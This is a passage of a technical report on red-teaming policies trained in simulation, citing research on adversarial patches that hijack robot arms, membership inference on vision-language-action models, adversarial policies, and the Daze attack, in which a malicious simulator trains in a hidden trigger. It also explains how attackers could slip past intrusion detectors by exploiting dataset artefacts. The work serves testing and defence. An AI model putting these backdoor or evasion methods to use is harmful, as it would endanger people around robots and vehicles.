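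An opponent of such a policy would have to identify the range of friction values the simulator used, rather than a single value. This is feasible with shadow policies. Training eight policies for each of five candidate ranges would take 40 runs, or 15 days on one graphics processor at nine hours a run. A genetic search that tried 1,000 candidate simulators would take more than a year on the same processor.

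The shadow method can also be redundant. To use it, the opponent must measure how the target performs in each candidate environment, and those measurements already show which road surface the target handles worst. Learning which environment the target trained in helps only if it points to a weakness the opponent hasn't measured, such as trouble with a kind of pedestrian missing from that simulator.

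### What later work adds

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, seem to contradict Pan and colleagues. They proved that, for agents that accept goals, the more capable the agent is, the more accurately an outsider can recover the workings of its environment from its choices. To learn how often a certain action leads to a certain result, the outsider offers the agent a choice between two goals, getting that result at most *k* times in *n* attempts or getting it more than *k* times. A competent agent picks the likelier goal, and the value of *k* at which it switches reveals the probability.

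If *p* is the true probability, *n* is the longest sequence of sub-goals the agent can handle, and *d* is the largest fraction by which its success rate falls short of the best possible, the error is at most

√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *d*))).

With *n* = 50 and *d* = 0.04, this limits the error to about 0.10 for an event of probability 0.5 and about 0.0065 for an event of probability 0.001, which is more than six times the probability itself. The guarantee is therefore weakest for rare events, relative to their probability, and these are the events where an opponent would most like to find the simulator's errors.

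The two papers are compatible because Pan and colleagues discussed policies that cope with many environments, while Richens and colleagues studied agents that pursue many goals in one environment. Richens and colleagues' experiment used a random environment with only 20 states, and their proof requires the agent to observe everything. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) adds that real agents are better at some tasks than others, and gives guarantees only for particular transitions that an agent handles well. If a driving policy accepts only a route, a tester can't give it most of the queries this method needs.

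Researchers have also recently tried to identify the training data itself. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They fine-tuned one called OpenVLA on half of the demonstrations in LIBERO, a simulated set of robot-arm tasks, and held back the rest. The attacker gives the model the images from a demonstration and compares its actions with the recorded ones. A close match suggests that the model was trained on that demonstration. Given one training example and one held-back example, the attacker could identify the training example 92% of the time from a single step, and almost every time from a whole demonstration. With random dropout, the best defence they tried, the single-step figure fell to 72%, and the robot still completed 67% of its tasks.

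This leak is stronger than the one Pan and colleagues found, but the conditions favoured it. For one set of tasks, training drew 3.2 million examples from 216 demonstrations, so the model saw each demonstration many times, whereas self-play keeps generating new situations. *TrajDeleter* (2024) tested policies trained from fixed recordings and found that loss, the usual measure of error in training, was almost the same for trajectories the policy had trained on as for others. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) detected traces of individual training prompts in language models, but less reliably for prompts the model had already mastered. If driving policies behave similarly, training on ordinary traffic, which they handle well, would be the hardest to detect.

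Identifying a demonstration is also different from finding a gap in coverage. The held-back demonstrations in Peng and colleagues' test came from the same tasks as the others, and nothing suggests that the robot would fail on them.

When training data is synthetic, an opponent might care more about which generator produced it, because every generator makes characteristic mistakes. *Training Data Provenance Verification* (2025) checks whether an image classifier was trained on a particular generator's images, by training one shadow model on that generator's output and applying a statistical test. In one trial it correctly identified all 64 suspect models. A similar test might reveal which world model generated a driving policy's training scenes, but the published results cover only image classifiers.

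Pan and colleagues' main finding still holds for policies that learn in one fixed environment, and repeated demonstrations leak even more information. None of these studies recovered the settings of a simulator that used broad randomization. A developer can test whether this is possible by giving a test team a list of plausible settings and seeing whether the team can use shadow policies to identify the real ones.

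### Attacks that transfer from a substitute

An opponent with the simulator can train a substitute policy, find attacks that work on it, and try them on the target. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) tested this on four Atari games and three learning algorithms. They calculated how each pixel affected the policy's preference for its best action, then shifted every pixel slightly in the direction that weakened that preference. When they used the target's own weights for this calculation, a shift of 0.1% of the brightness range often cut the score by half or more.

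Attacks calculated on a substitute were weaker but often still worked. They transferred best when the substitute was trained with the same algorithm as the target. When the attacker changed a few pixels by a lot instead of all pixels by a little, even a substitute trained with a different algorithm was nearly as useful as the real weights in most cases.

These results show that an opponent with the simulator can often exploit a model without its weights. Every attacker in the experiment had the simulator, so the results don't show how much it helped.

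In *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) combined the simulator with recordings of the target. Their task was CartPole, in which a policy balances a pole on a moving cart. The attacker trained an imitation of the target on the recordings, looked for small input changes that altered the imitation's action, and applied them to the target. Against one policy, when the imitation was trained on 1,000 recorded steps, these changes altered the target's action about 3 times in a 500-step episode. With 5,000 steps, they altered it 175 times. At ten decisions a second, 5,000 steps would take just over eight minutes to record. However, CartPole's state is only four numbers, and the attacker could see all of them. Someone following a car would have less complete information.

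### Simulator knowledge compared with queries

Attacks on robot arms come closest to showing how much the simulator itself helps an attacker. *VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a substitute model to design patches, which are pictures placed in the camera's view, without querying the target models. In one comparison, the substitute and three of the targets were all versions of OpenVLA, and the targets had trained on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks. The strongest earlier attack made these targets fail in 96% of trials on average when the substitute had also trained on LIBERO, but in only 38% when the substitute had trained on recordings of real robots. A patch of random noise made them fail in 34%. On these figures, nearly all of the attack's advantage over random noise came from using a substitute trained on the same simulated tasks.

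Fu and colleagues' own attack made the same three targets fail more than 99% of the time with either substitute. It makes the model mistake the patch for the robot's own arm, which appears in both simulated and real images. Even a plain picture of a robot arm, which took no model to make, raised one OpenVLA model's failure rate from 16% to 66%. The attack was much less effective against CronusVLA, which has a different design and never failed more than 29% of the time.

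The evidence on the earlier attack conflicts. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also reports a test of a version that used patches made from real-robot recordings, in which the same three types of target failed every time. This makes it hard to say how much the simulator helped, and a tester would need to repeat the comparison on their own model.

Han and colleagues also developed an attack that uses only queries. It tries many variations of a patch and moves towards those that bring the model's predicted actions closest to the attacker's choice. OpenVLA failed in 86% of trials when the queried model had trained on LIBERO, and in 79.3% when it had trained on real recordings. It failed in 100% of trials when the attack had full access to the weights, and in 39.5% with a harmless patch. Against another model, π₀-FAST, the query attack and the attack with full access both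 caused failure in every trial. The attack in *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) instead develops a patch on a substitute model and relies on it transferring to the target, because different robot models represent images in similar ways. In Han and colleagues' test, that attack made π₀-FAST fail in only 26% of trials, compared with 20.8% for the harmless patch.

A good query attack can therefore make the simulator unnecessary, but it needs many queries. Han and colleagues used 204,800 per patch. In a test with a sixteenth as many, the success rate fell from 100% to 49%. An opponent who had to try each variation on a physical robot, at one a minute, would need 142 days of continuous testing for one patch and would probably be detected.

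An opponent benefits most from knowing the simulator when they get few or no tries at the target, or when each try is slow, expensive or risky. For example, a driver who wants to cause a crash loses time on every failed attempt and may attract the police. With the simulator, that driver could rehearse thousands of approaches in private and try only the best one on the road.

Knowing about the simulator helps an opponent much less if they have the model's weights or can query a copy without limit, as in the attacks on Go programs, and it may not help at all if many models share the weakness. If opponents can easily buy the product, keeping the simulator secret probably won't protect it much.

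All of these attacks altered what the policy saw. No experiment gave an opponent a list of what the simulator had left out and asked them to use it to stage a situation. To measure how much such a list helps, a developer can run the earlier comparison of informed and uninformed opponents at several query limits, such as 0, 100 and 10,000. The limit at which the uninformed opponent does as well as the informed one shows how many queries the list saves.

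## Searching for inputs that break the trained model

After listing the simulator's assumptions and rating the opponent's access, a tester can start attacking the model. This is called red-teaming, because part of the team plays the enemy. For example, in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) at ETH Zurich attacked two controllers that had learned in simulation to walk ANYmal, a four-legged robot. One was a deliberately simple design that sensed only the robot's own body and had no memory. The other also sensed the terrain and remembered recent events, and a team had used it in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics contest held underground.

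Their method, put in general terms, has seven steps:

1. Choose the channels through which the opponent can act, such as the model's sensors, its commands or the objects around it.
2. Limit how large each change can be and how fast it can vary, using measurements from real operation.
3. Define a failure, such as a fall, and reward the attacker for causing it.
4. Train the attacker in the simulator against a frozen copy of the model.
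5. Tighten the limits until the attack stops working, to find the smallest attack that succeeds.
6. Repeat the attack on the real machine.
7. Retrain the model on the attacks, then train a new attacker against the repaired model.

### Channels and limits

Shi and colleagues let the attacker disturb the contest controller by adding errors to the robot's estimate of its own orientation, altering the speed commands, and pushing on the feet. They didn't let it alter the joint sensor readings because modern joint sensors make negligible errors.

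The team based the attacker's limits on experience with real robots. They compared the robot's orientation estimate with a motion-capture system while it walked indoors on flat ground and found errors of up to almost 3 degrees, so they let the attacker shift the estimate by up to 3 degrees in each direction. Commands could reach 0.5 metres per second, or 0.5 radians per second for turning, and pushes on the feet could reach 15 newtons, roughly the weight of a 1.5 kg bag. No value could change by more than a tenth of its maximum in one 0.02-second step, so an attack needed at least 0.2 seconds to reach full strength.

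The limit on speed matters because attackers trained by reinforcement learning tend to flip between the two extremes at every opportunity, while real sensor errors drift. The team also penalized attackers whose output could jump in response to small changes in their input. For each layer of the attacker's network, they added up the absolute weights feeding each unit and took the largest sum. The product of these sums across layers is an upper bound on how much the network can amplify a change. If three layers have largest sums of 2, 3 and 4, changing each input by up to 0.01 can move the output by at most 0.24.

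These limits make each disturbance realistic, but few outsiders could do what the attacker did. It received the same observations as the controller it was attacking and could respond to them 50 times a second. It could also control the error in the robot's orientation estimate, which would be even harder for an outsider. The experiment is best read as a search for the worst case that ordinary errors and commands could produce together.

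The assumption list already records who could create each condition. A security test also needs to record what that person could see at the time, and it may need to include ways to attack that a study of accidents would miss. For example, someone who can get close to a parked vehicle could tamper with its camera. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that use scratches on the lens.

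### Rewarding failures

When Shi and colleagues trained an attacker with the opposite of the controller's reward, the attacker never learned to make the robot fall.

This happens because the walking reward covers much more than staying upright. At every step, it also penalizes faults such as poor speed tracking and excessive motor effort. Suppose a stumbling robot loses one point per step, and a fall ends the episode. An attacker whose reward is the negative of the robot's earns a point for every step of stumbling and nothing after a fall, so it does best by keeping the robot on its feet and walking badly.

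The reward that worked takes a point from the attacker for every step the robot survives. It adds small bonuses for tilting the robot, shaking it, and pushing its motors past their torque limits. The attacker then maximizes

E[ Σ *g*ᵗ · (bonuses at step *t* − 1 if the robot is still up) ] − *c* · (product of the layer totals),

where *g* is the discount factor and *c* sets the strength of the smoothness penalty. When the team removed the survival term, the attacker failed. Without the tilt and shake bonuses it still succeeded, but took 650 rounds of training instead of 240, and without the torque bonus it took 720.

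Some researchers still prefer the opposite-reward method. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025), which also attacks ANYmal in simulation, uses it to avoid designing a reward by hand. The method is a reasonable way to measure how much performance an attacker can destroy, but if an attacker trained this way causes no falls, a tester can't conclude that the robot is hard to topple.

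### Random pushes, volunteers and a trained attacker

Before attacking the contest controller, Shi and colleagues compared their method with four standard tests on the simple controller. The robot walked forward on flat ground at 0.4 metres per second while forces of up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis pushed its body. The standard tests applied a constant push of random size and direction, random pushes that changed every two seconds, pushes of maximum strength in random directions, or a single blow lasting 0.2 seconds. None caused a fall in 1,000 trials. The trained attacker, under the same force limit, made the robot fall every time.

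The comparison isn't quite fair, because the attacker could change its push at every control step, which the random tests didn't allow. But the speed of these changes probably isn't the main reason for the difference. In a separate comparison with human attackers, the team limited a trained attacker to five changes a second and hid the robot's joint readings from it. The attacker still brought the robot down in 1.38 seconds on average, although in this test it could alter the robot's commands as well as push.

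The human attackers were 100 volunteers with a background in robotics. Each had five minutes to topple the simulated robot, using joysticks to control the pushes on it and its sideways and turning commands. Three succeeded, and the robot survived their attacks for averages of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds.

That result shows how little a short manual test can reveal. Unlike the volunteers, the trained attacker had practised against the controller at length, so the result doesn't mean that only 3% of people could defeat it.

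Because the simple controller had not been trained against random pushes, Shi and colleagues trained a similar one, with terrain sensing added, under random pushes of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second. This domain randomization helped the new controller withstand stronger attacks than one trained without it, but an attacker with the same 100-newton limit still made it fall.

Every individual push in that attack was within the training range, but training had not prepared the controller for the sequence. Random training can miss such sequences because they come up so rarely. For example, if a fall required ten pushes in a row, each in the right one of four directions, random pushes would produce the sequence about once in a million tries. A long training run might include a few of these, too few to have much influence on what the controller learns.

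### The smallest attack that works

The team first attacked the contest controller with only orientation errors and hostile commands, because they could not reproduce exact forces on a real robot. With errors of up to 3 degrees, the attack toppled the simulated robot. It also destabilized the real one, and the operators stopped that test just before the robot hit the ground to avoid damage. When the team scaled the errors down to 2 degrees, the robot stayed up in both simulation and reality.

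The agreement at both levels is good evidence that the simulator was accurate enough to predict this failure, though the paper doesn't report how many times the team ran the real test. The margin is also uncomfortably small, since the errors measured on an easy indoor floor reached almost 3 degrees and they grow on slippery or uneven ground. Shi and colleagues call the risk of such a failure in ordinary operation non-negligible, but they did not measure how often natural errors and commands would occur in the harmful order, which could be very rare.

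A threshold like this is more useful than a pass or a fail because a developer can compare it between versions of a controller. To find thresholds efficiently, the team trained attackers under randomly chosen force limits and gave them the current limit as an input. The team then lowered the limit until the robot survived. On several kinds of terrain, these thresholds ranked the controllers in the expected order, with the one trained without random pushes at the bottom and the one retrained on attacks at the top.

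The true threshold may be lower than the measured one. In the test of the contest controller, the attack at 2 degrees was a scaled-down copy of the attack at 3 degrees. An attacker trained with a 2-degree limit might have found an attack that worked.

A successful attack also doesn't prove that the simulator caused the failure. In simulation, the team attacked a conventional controller for another four-legged robot, the Unitree A1. This controller repeatedly plans the robot's next movements from physics equations instead of learning them in simulation, and the robot fell too. To show that a gap in training caused a failure, a tester needs to fill the gap, retrain the model, and check that the same attack becomes harder.

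### Two channels at once

Shi and colleagues also trained attackers with different combinations of the three channels (orientation errors, commands and pushes). Within the limits described above, no attacker made the robot fall using only one channel, but attackers using any two channels or all three did.

A tester who checked the listed assumptions one at a time would therefore have passed this controller. Testing combinations takes more work, because a list of 20 assumptions contains 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. But one trained attacker can control many of them at once, and in this study the larger search still succeeded.

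The order of events also mattered. On stairs, an attacker that could sense the terrain first turned the robot towards the edge of a step and then made it fall. On flat ground, it skipped the turn and attacked straight away. A test that applied each command separately would probably miss the attack used on stairs.

### Unfamiliar opponents and trained ones

In these experiments the attacker changed the robot's inputs and the forces on its body. A driver or pedestrian usually can't do that, but can choose how to behave in front of the robot. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) studied this situation in simulated games between two robots. An adversarial policy acts in the same environment as another policy and is trained to make it fail. The target policies had learned by self-play for between 680 million and 1.36 billion steps.

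In one game, a humanoid runner tries to cross a line while another humanoid tries to stop it. The ordinary blocker, which had trained with the runner, won 47% of games. The adversarial policy won 86%. It stayed on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why the adversarial policy won, Gleave and colleagues fixed the runner's view of its opponent at a typical starting position, so that it could no longer see what the blocker was doing. The partly blinded runner beat the adversarial policy in 99% of games, but it lost 78% of games against the ordinary blocker, up from 47%. The adversarial policy was therefore winning by influencing what the runner saw, not by physically getting in its way.

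An unfamiliar opponent was not enough to cause this. Opponents that moved at random or did nothing were well outside the targets' training, but they won less than 1% of matches in the running game and in sumo wrestling. Yet the random opponent produced activity in the targets' networks that was almost as unusual as the activity the adversarial policy produced.

The exception was a penalty shoot-out, where the random and motionless goalkeepers won 30% to 50% of games. Some of those wins may have happened only because the kicker missed an open goal.

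An omission on the assumption list may therefore turn out to be harmless. But surviving a few odd situations, or thousands of random ones, says little about whether a trained opponent could find a harmful one. (The later section on withheld scenarios explains what random tests can establish statistically.)

Recent work on robot arms supports this, with one qualification. In *Tex3D*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) repainted the objects a robot handles. The models tolerated colour changes and random noise fairly well, but optimized surface patterns raised their failure rate to as much as 96.7%. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) placed printed patterns under objects in simulated tasks. A random pattern reduced the success rate of the model LaWAM only from 99% to 92%, while a pattern optimized on a different model, FastWAM, reduced it to 42%. FastWAM itself was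 more fragile, even to a random pattern, which reduced its success rate from 95.5% to 62%. The best optimized pattern reduced it to 32.5%.

A third of FastWAM's successes therefore disappeared without any skill from the attacker, so every attack needs a random or ordinary control. Without one, a tester can't tell whether the attack exploits the model or whether any unusual input would make the model fail.

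Trained opponents don't always win. In sumo between humanoids, falling over loses the game, so the adversarial policy learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. It beat one target in 88% of games but two others in only 62% and 45%, which was worse than ordinary opponents managed. The attack also did poorly when the wrestlers had four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues suggest that targets are harder to fool when the opponent controls fewer of the numbers they observe, and it controlled 15 with four-legged bodies, compared with 24 with humanoids. But four legs are also more stable than two, so the experiment doesn't show which difference was responsible.

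The attacks took little compute. Each adversarial policy trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as its target, and this took about eight hours on four processor cores. The attacker needed access to the target's actions but not its weights.

Gleave and colleagues chose games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and point out that in a cooperative activity such as driving, even the best possible policy may be exploitable. For example, a driver who is prepared to ram another car can usually cause a crash. A red team for a driving policy should therefore reward its attacker only for crashes that a competent driver in the targeted car could have avoided.

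### Repairing the model and attacking again

A small experiment by Shi and colleagues comes close to the central question of whether an attacker can exploit what training left out. They trained the simple controller with random pushes from the front and back only, within 45 degrees of the direction of travel. They then trained an attacker that had no information about this omission, and it toppled the robot with sideways pushes to the left. After they retrained the controller on this attack, a second attacker found the corresponding weakness on the right. Retraining on that attack too made the controller more resistant to pushes from both sides.

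Because the attacker had a copy of the controller and unlimited tries, it could be trained without any information about what the controller's training lacked. A person with that information could have skipped training an attacker. The team's own tests with steady pushes showed that the controller was weak from the side.

Training a model on the attacks found against it is called adversarial training. For the contest controller, Shi and colleagues continued the original training but gave each run a 5% chance of including the trained attacker in place of the usual random disturbances. They kept the share small because constant attacks can make a controller too cautious. They then trained new attackers against the retrained controller, and none succeeded, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, the largest the team considered realistic. The retrained controller also kept the real robot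 upright while an operator gave it extra shoves.

The repair barely affected ordinary walking. Across four types of terrain, the average error in following speed commands changed by less than 0.01 metres per second. Average joint torque changed by less than 2 newton metres, and it fell on two of the four terrains.

Gleave and colleagues had less success with the same remedy. Retraining the runner against the adversarial policy reduced that policy's wins from 87% to about 10%, but the runner lost its skill against the ordinary blocker. Mixing both opponents in the retraining mostly prevented this, although the ordinary blocker still won 57% of games, up from 48%. New adversarial policies then beat both retrained runners at least as often as the first had beaten the original. They won by lying down and tripping the runner, whereas the original runner had fallen over at the sight of its opponent.

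The two studies probably got different results because one attacker had more freedom than the other. The attacker at ETH Zurich could use only tightly limited orientation errors, commands and pushes, so a modest amount of retraining could cover the most dangerous sequences. An attacker with a humanoid body can do far more, and blocking one trick left others available. Drivers and pedestrians have even more freedom, so a developer should expect several rounds of repair and attack, as has happened with Go programs.

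A failed second attack is limited evidence that a repair worked, because each attacker's training run tends to settle on a single strategy. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee finding every weakness. By changing the attacker's reward, they trained one attacker that made the robot fall, another that made its body hit its own front leg and a third that overloaded a knee motor. They did not attack the contest controller's terrain sensing, which supplies 208 of its inputs. Before accepting a repair, a tester should run several new attackers with different starting points, rewards and channels.

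### Objects that mislead a robot arm

An opponent can attack a machine that works from camera images by preparing an object in advance and leaving it in view. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Patch* on a policy trained in simulation to guide a gripper to a target using a wrist-mounted camera. Their attack is a second object whose surface pattern draws the gripper away from the target.

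Designing the pattern means calculating how each spot of colour affects the policy's action. Ordinary robot simulators can't do this, so the team drew the object with separate software that can, and pasted it into the simulated scene. They averaged the effect over many distances and angles because the camera moves with the arm. The process took about five hours on one graphics card and required the policy's weights. The finished pattern also worked in simulation against three policies with different network designs, which failed in 70% to 78% of trials, compared with 81% for the original target.

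The choice of goal mattered here, as it had for the walking robot. A pattern designed only to make the policy's actions as wrong as possible caused failure in 15% of simulated trials, while one designed to pull the gripper towards the object caused failure in 82%. With the first pattern, the arm tended to swing away until the object left the camera's view, and the policy then recovered.

The team then made real versions of the objects and tested them with a Fetch robot in two settings, with 30 trials for each object:

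| Target | Attacking object | Failures in simulation | Failures on the real robot | Real gripper went to the attacking object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup can | Cube | 80.6% | 73.3% | 60.0% |
| Soup can | Cylinder | 84.6% | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Cube-shaped object | Cube | 83.0% | 60.0% | 50.0% |
| Cube-shaped object | Cylinder | 85.4% | 63.3% | 53.3% |

The attack was 7 to 23 percentage points less effective on the real robot than in simulation, which Lee and colleagues attribute to lighting, shadows and print quality. Attackers thus face a sim-to-real gap too, and Lee and colleagues narrowed it the way developers do, by varying the simulated lighting while they designed the pattern. The attack was weaker when the real lighting changed during the task, but it still caused failure in half of the trials.

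The paper doesn't report how often the real robot failed with a plain object of the same shape in view, so some of these failures may have had nothing to do with the pattern. The last column is more convincing because it shows that the robot went to the attacking object in at least half of the trials, which ordinary failures would be unlikely to cause. This is strong evidence that an attack developed entirely in simulation can work on a real machine, although it comes from one robot and a simple reaching task.

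### Stripes that mislead depth estimation

Some physical attacks on machines do not exploit their training in simulation. *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, September 2026) described a weakness in stereo cameras, which estimate distance by comparing two images taken side by side. Researchers led by Sara Rampazzi projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. This made an autonomous vehicle's perception system underestimate the distance to part of that vehicle by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking.

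The error comes from the geometry. A stereo system finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted, in pixels. The distance is

distance = (focal length in pixels × gap between the cameras) / shift.

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 0.3 metres apart, a shift of 30 pixels between their images means that the object is 10 metres away. If the object has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, shifts of 20 and 40 pixels match almost as well, which would put it at 15 or 7.5 metres. *DepthVanish* (2025) describes the same ambiguity but found that repeating a pattern inside a small patch had almost no effect in one test, where the system estimated 7.1 metres for a true distance of 7. The surroundings of a patch probably help the system pick the right match, so an attacker has to design the pattern carefully. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth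 Estimation* (2025) lists repeated blocks as one of three critical features of an effective patch, along with dense gaps and sharp edges.

The evidence doesn't show that synthetic training data caused the Florida result. Developers often train depth models on computer-generated images, but the university's announcement names neither the AI models nor the data that trained them. Conventional depth algorithms, which aren't trained on images, have the same weakness. To check for a link, a tester could train one depth model on synthetic scenes with few repeated patterns and another on scenes with many, then compare them on real stripes.

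The result still matters for a driving policy that learned from exact positions, like the self-play policies described earlier. During that training, a car ahead that is driving normally never appears to jump from 10 metres away to 7.5 metres. A red team can add that jump as a channel, limit its size to what real stereo cameras produce, and test whether the policy makes the car brake so hard that the car behind hits it.

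For depth systems that use conventional algorithms, Rampazzi's team wrote a software change that recognizes repeated patterns and stops the system from choosing a wrong match. They also modified the AI models to respond differently when such patterns appear. They chose these changes over training the systems on more examples of difficult patterns. This approach suits the weakness because fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error without an attacker, and no training set could include every repeating pattern.

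## Checking the simulator and synthetic data for artefacts and tampering

Besides attacking a finished model, an opponent could tamper with the simulator or the training data so that the model learns a weakness. Similar weaknesses arise by accident when simulated data contain an artefact, a pattern that is unrelated to the task but that a model can learn to rely on.

To check for both, a developer can list the stages of the pipeline and who could change each one:

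| Stage | Who could alter it | What an alteration might do |
|---|---|---|
| Assets and maps | Suppliers of 3D models and maps, contributors to shared libraries | Put the same object beside every dangerous event, or leave out a kind of sign |
| Physics code | The simulator's developers, maintainers of the libraries it uses, a cloud provider that runs it | Change what a command does when a chosen object is in view |
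| Scenario generator | The developer's own staff, anyone who can edit the settings files | Stop a particular situation from ever occurring in training |
| World model | Whoever trained it, whoever hosts the download, suppliers of video | Predict false consequences for some actions |
| Labels and rewards | Labelling contractors, staff who write the reward function | Score a dangerous outcome as a success |

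Honest mistakes happen at the same stages, as with the yield and stop signs on the Tartu map.

### Header values that revealed simulated attacks

The best-known accidental case comes from network security. In 1998 and 1999 DARPA sponsored tests of intrusion detectors, programs that watch network traffic for signs of an attack. Real traffic contains private emails and passwords, so MIT's Lincoln Laboratory simulated it. *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000) describes a test bed that imitated a small government site. The test bed produced three weeks of training traffic and two weeks of test traffic, with more than 200 attacks of 58 types.

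*An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data* (Mahoney and Chan, 2003) showed that a detector could find many of these attacks without learning anything about how attacks work. One clue was the time to live (TTL), a number in the header of every packet. The sender's operating system sets it, usually to 64, 128 or 255, and each router subtracts one. In several unrelated kinds of attack, packets arrived with a TTL of 253 or 126, and no packet in the training traffic had either value. Ordinary packets mostly had 254 or 127, according to the data-mining newsletter KDnuggets (2007). Mahoney and Chan think the laboratory had generated the attacks and the ordinary traffic on different machines, with the attacking machines one router further away.

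To see how much such accidents could help a detector, they built one that they said "could not possibly work". It checked one byte of the packet that opens each incoming connection and raised an alarm at any value that had not occurred in training. They then repeated the test with real traffic from a university server mixed into both the training and test data.

| Byte examined | Attacks detected (of 177) | False alarms | Attacks detected with real traffic added | False alarms with real traffic added |
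|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third byte of the sender's address | 79 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| TTL | 24 | 4 | 5 | 43 |
| Packet size, low byte | 15 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The best version caught 45% of the attacks, while the top four systems in the official evaluation had caught 40% to 55% of the attacks they were designed to detect. This version worked because the simulated traffic was far too regular. In two weeks of attack-free simulated traffic, only 29 different outside addresses opened connections, compared with 24,924 in the real traffic. The simulated packets had 9 different TTL values and the real ones had 177.

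The claim on KDnuggets that all the malicious packets had a TTL of 126 or 253 is exaggerated, since checking the TTL found only 24 attacks. But the artefacts also mattered for LERAD, a more sophisticated detector that Mahoney and Chan had developed. When they added real traffic to a test of LERAD, its detections fell from 87 to 30. Detections with a plausible explanation fell from 49 to 25, and those without one fell from 38 to 5. The real traffic removed most of the suspect detections, but it also made genuine detection harder.

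An attacker who knew the expected TTL values could have hidden by choosing a different starting value. A packet that leaves with a TTL of 129 and passes two routers arrives with 127, which the detector would accept as normal. Two attacks on mail servers stood out because they skipped the usual greeting at the start of a connection, and Mahoney and Chan point out that adding one would have been simple. Neither change would have weakened the attacks. Knowing a simulator's quirks could therefore help an opponent, although Mahoney and Chan worked this out from the data and did not run disguised attacks. On a real network, even an attacker who didn't know the expected values might have escaped detection, because the real traffic used to train the detector would have included the attacks' TTL values.

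Mahoney and Chan examined only the 1999 data, but they suspected that the 1998 data had the same faults because the laboratory had made both sets in the same way. Researchers built a popular benchmark, KDD'99, from the 1998 data. *KDD Cup 1999*, an entry in the dataset catalogue of the German research group FKIE-CAD, says that KDD'99 fixed some of the original problems and introduced others, including many duplicate records. A revised version, NSL-KDD, followed in 2009, and researchers were still testing on it in November 2026.

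### The same faults in newer data

Most widely used intrusion-detection benchmarks still rely on simulated or test-bed traffic, according to the review *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026). *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (Atif and Ali, 2026) found the TTL problem again in a current dataset derived from an Australian test bed, where the attacks and the ordinary traffic came from different machines.

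Atif and Ali trained detectors on this dataset and tested them on traffic from a Canadian one. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct. With the two TTL measurements removed, the detector scored above 0.99 on its own network and 0.05 on the other, where it missed 97% of attacks. Also removing four measurements of packet length made the result slightly worse. The score on the other network rose to 0.81 only after they removed three more measurements, while the score on the detector's own network barely changed. Removing the best-known artefact may therefore help very little. The 0.81 is probably somewhat too high, because they used results on the second network to decide which measurements to drop.

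Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, audited a dataset of attacks on internet-connected devices. In six of the seven attack types, a single machine had sent 99.5% of the attack traffic. The dataset's creators had also recorded each type in a separate period, so the time of recording revealed the type of attack. Adding the time as an input raised one model's score from 92.6% to 99.3%.

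The audit also found an attack that the models could barely detect without such clues. In DNS beaconing, an infected device quietly contacts its controller through ordinary-looking address lookups. Three of the four models caught 28% of this traffic when they had every measurement except the recording times, and none of it when they had only the size, timing and flow of the traffic. Roy and Minu think the models had memorized the attacker's address. That is plausible, but Roy and Minu removed port numbers and application details along with the address, so the result doesn't isolate the address's effect.

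Adding original data to synthetic training data can hide a problem like this. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that detectors trained only on synthetic traffic did worse on the original data, and that adding original data to the training restored their performance. But one of the two original datasets came from the same Australian test bed where Atif and Ali found the TTL flaw, so a good score on that dataset could mean that the detector had learned the artefact.

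### A simulator that trains in a backdoor

Someone who controls the simulator can create a false pattern on purpose. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* describes an attack called Daze, in which a malicious simulator teaches a policy to perform an action of the attacker's choice whenever it sees a trigger. It works like this:

1. Most of the time, the simulator behaves honestly.
2. In a small share of steps, it adds the trigger to what the policy observes.
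3. If the policy responds with something close to the attacker's target action, such as full acceleration, the simulator removes the trigger and shows the same moment again. Nothing has moved, and the policy carries on as usual.
4. If the policy does anything else, the simulator ignores its commands for several steps and carries out random actions instead. The further the policy was from the target action, the longer this lasts.

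Earlier attacks of this kind altered the rewards, which many developers calculate outside the simulator. Daze doesn't need to change or even see the rewards, because random actions score badly on almost any task. Let V be the value of carrying on normally from a given moment, and R the value of taking random actions for a while first. The policy gets V if it obeys the trigger and R if it ignores it, so it gains V − R by obeying. This gain is positive whenever the policy does better than random. In one test task, a robot earned 200 points for crossing a junction and lost 100 for a collision, so driving randomly near another robot scored badly.

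The simulator also never carries out the target action while the trigger is in view, so the attacker has in effect created a sim-to-real gap on purpose. The policy learns that accelerating when the trigger appears is harmless, and the harm shows up only in the real world.

Because obeying costs the policy almost nothing in training, its ordinary behaviour hardly suffers. The paper proves that a policy that is optimal in the tampered simulator always obeys the trigger and is also optimal in the honest simulator, provided that acting at random is never the best strategy. Real training only approaches the optimum, but the results came close:

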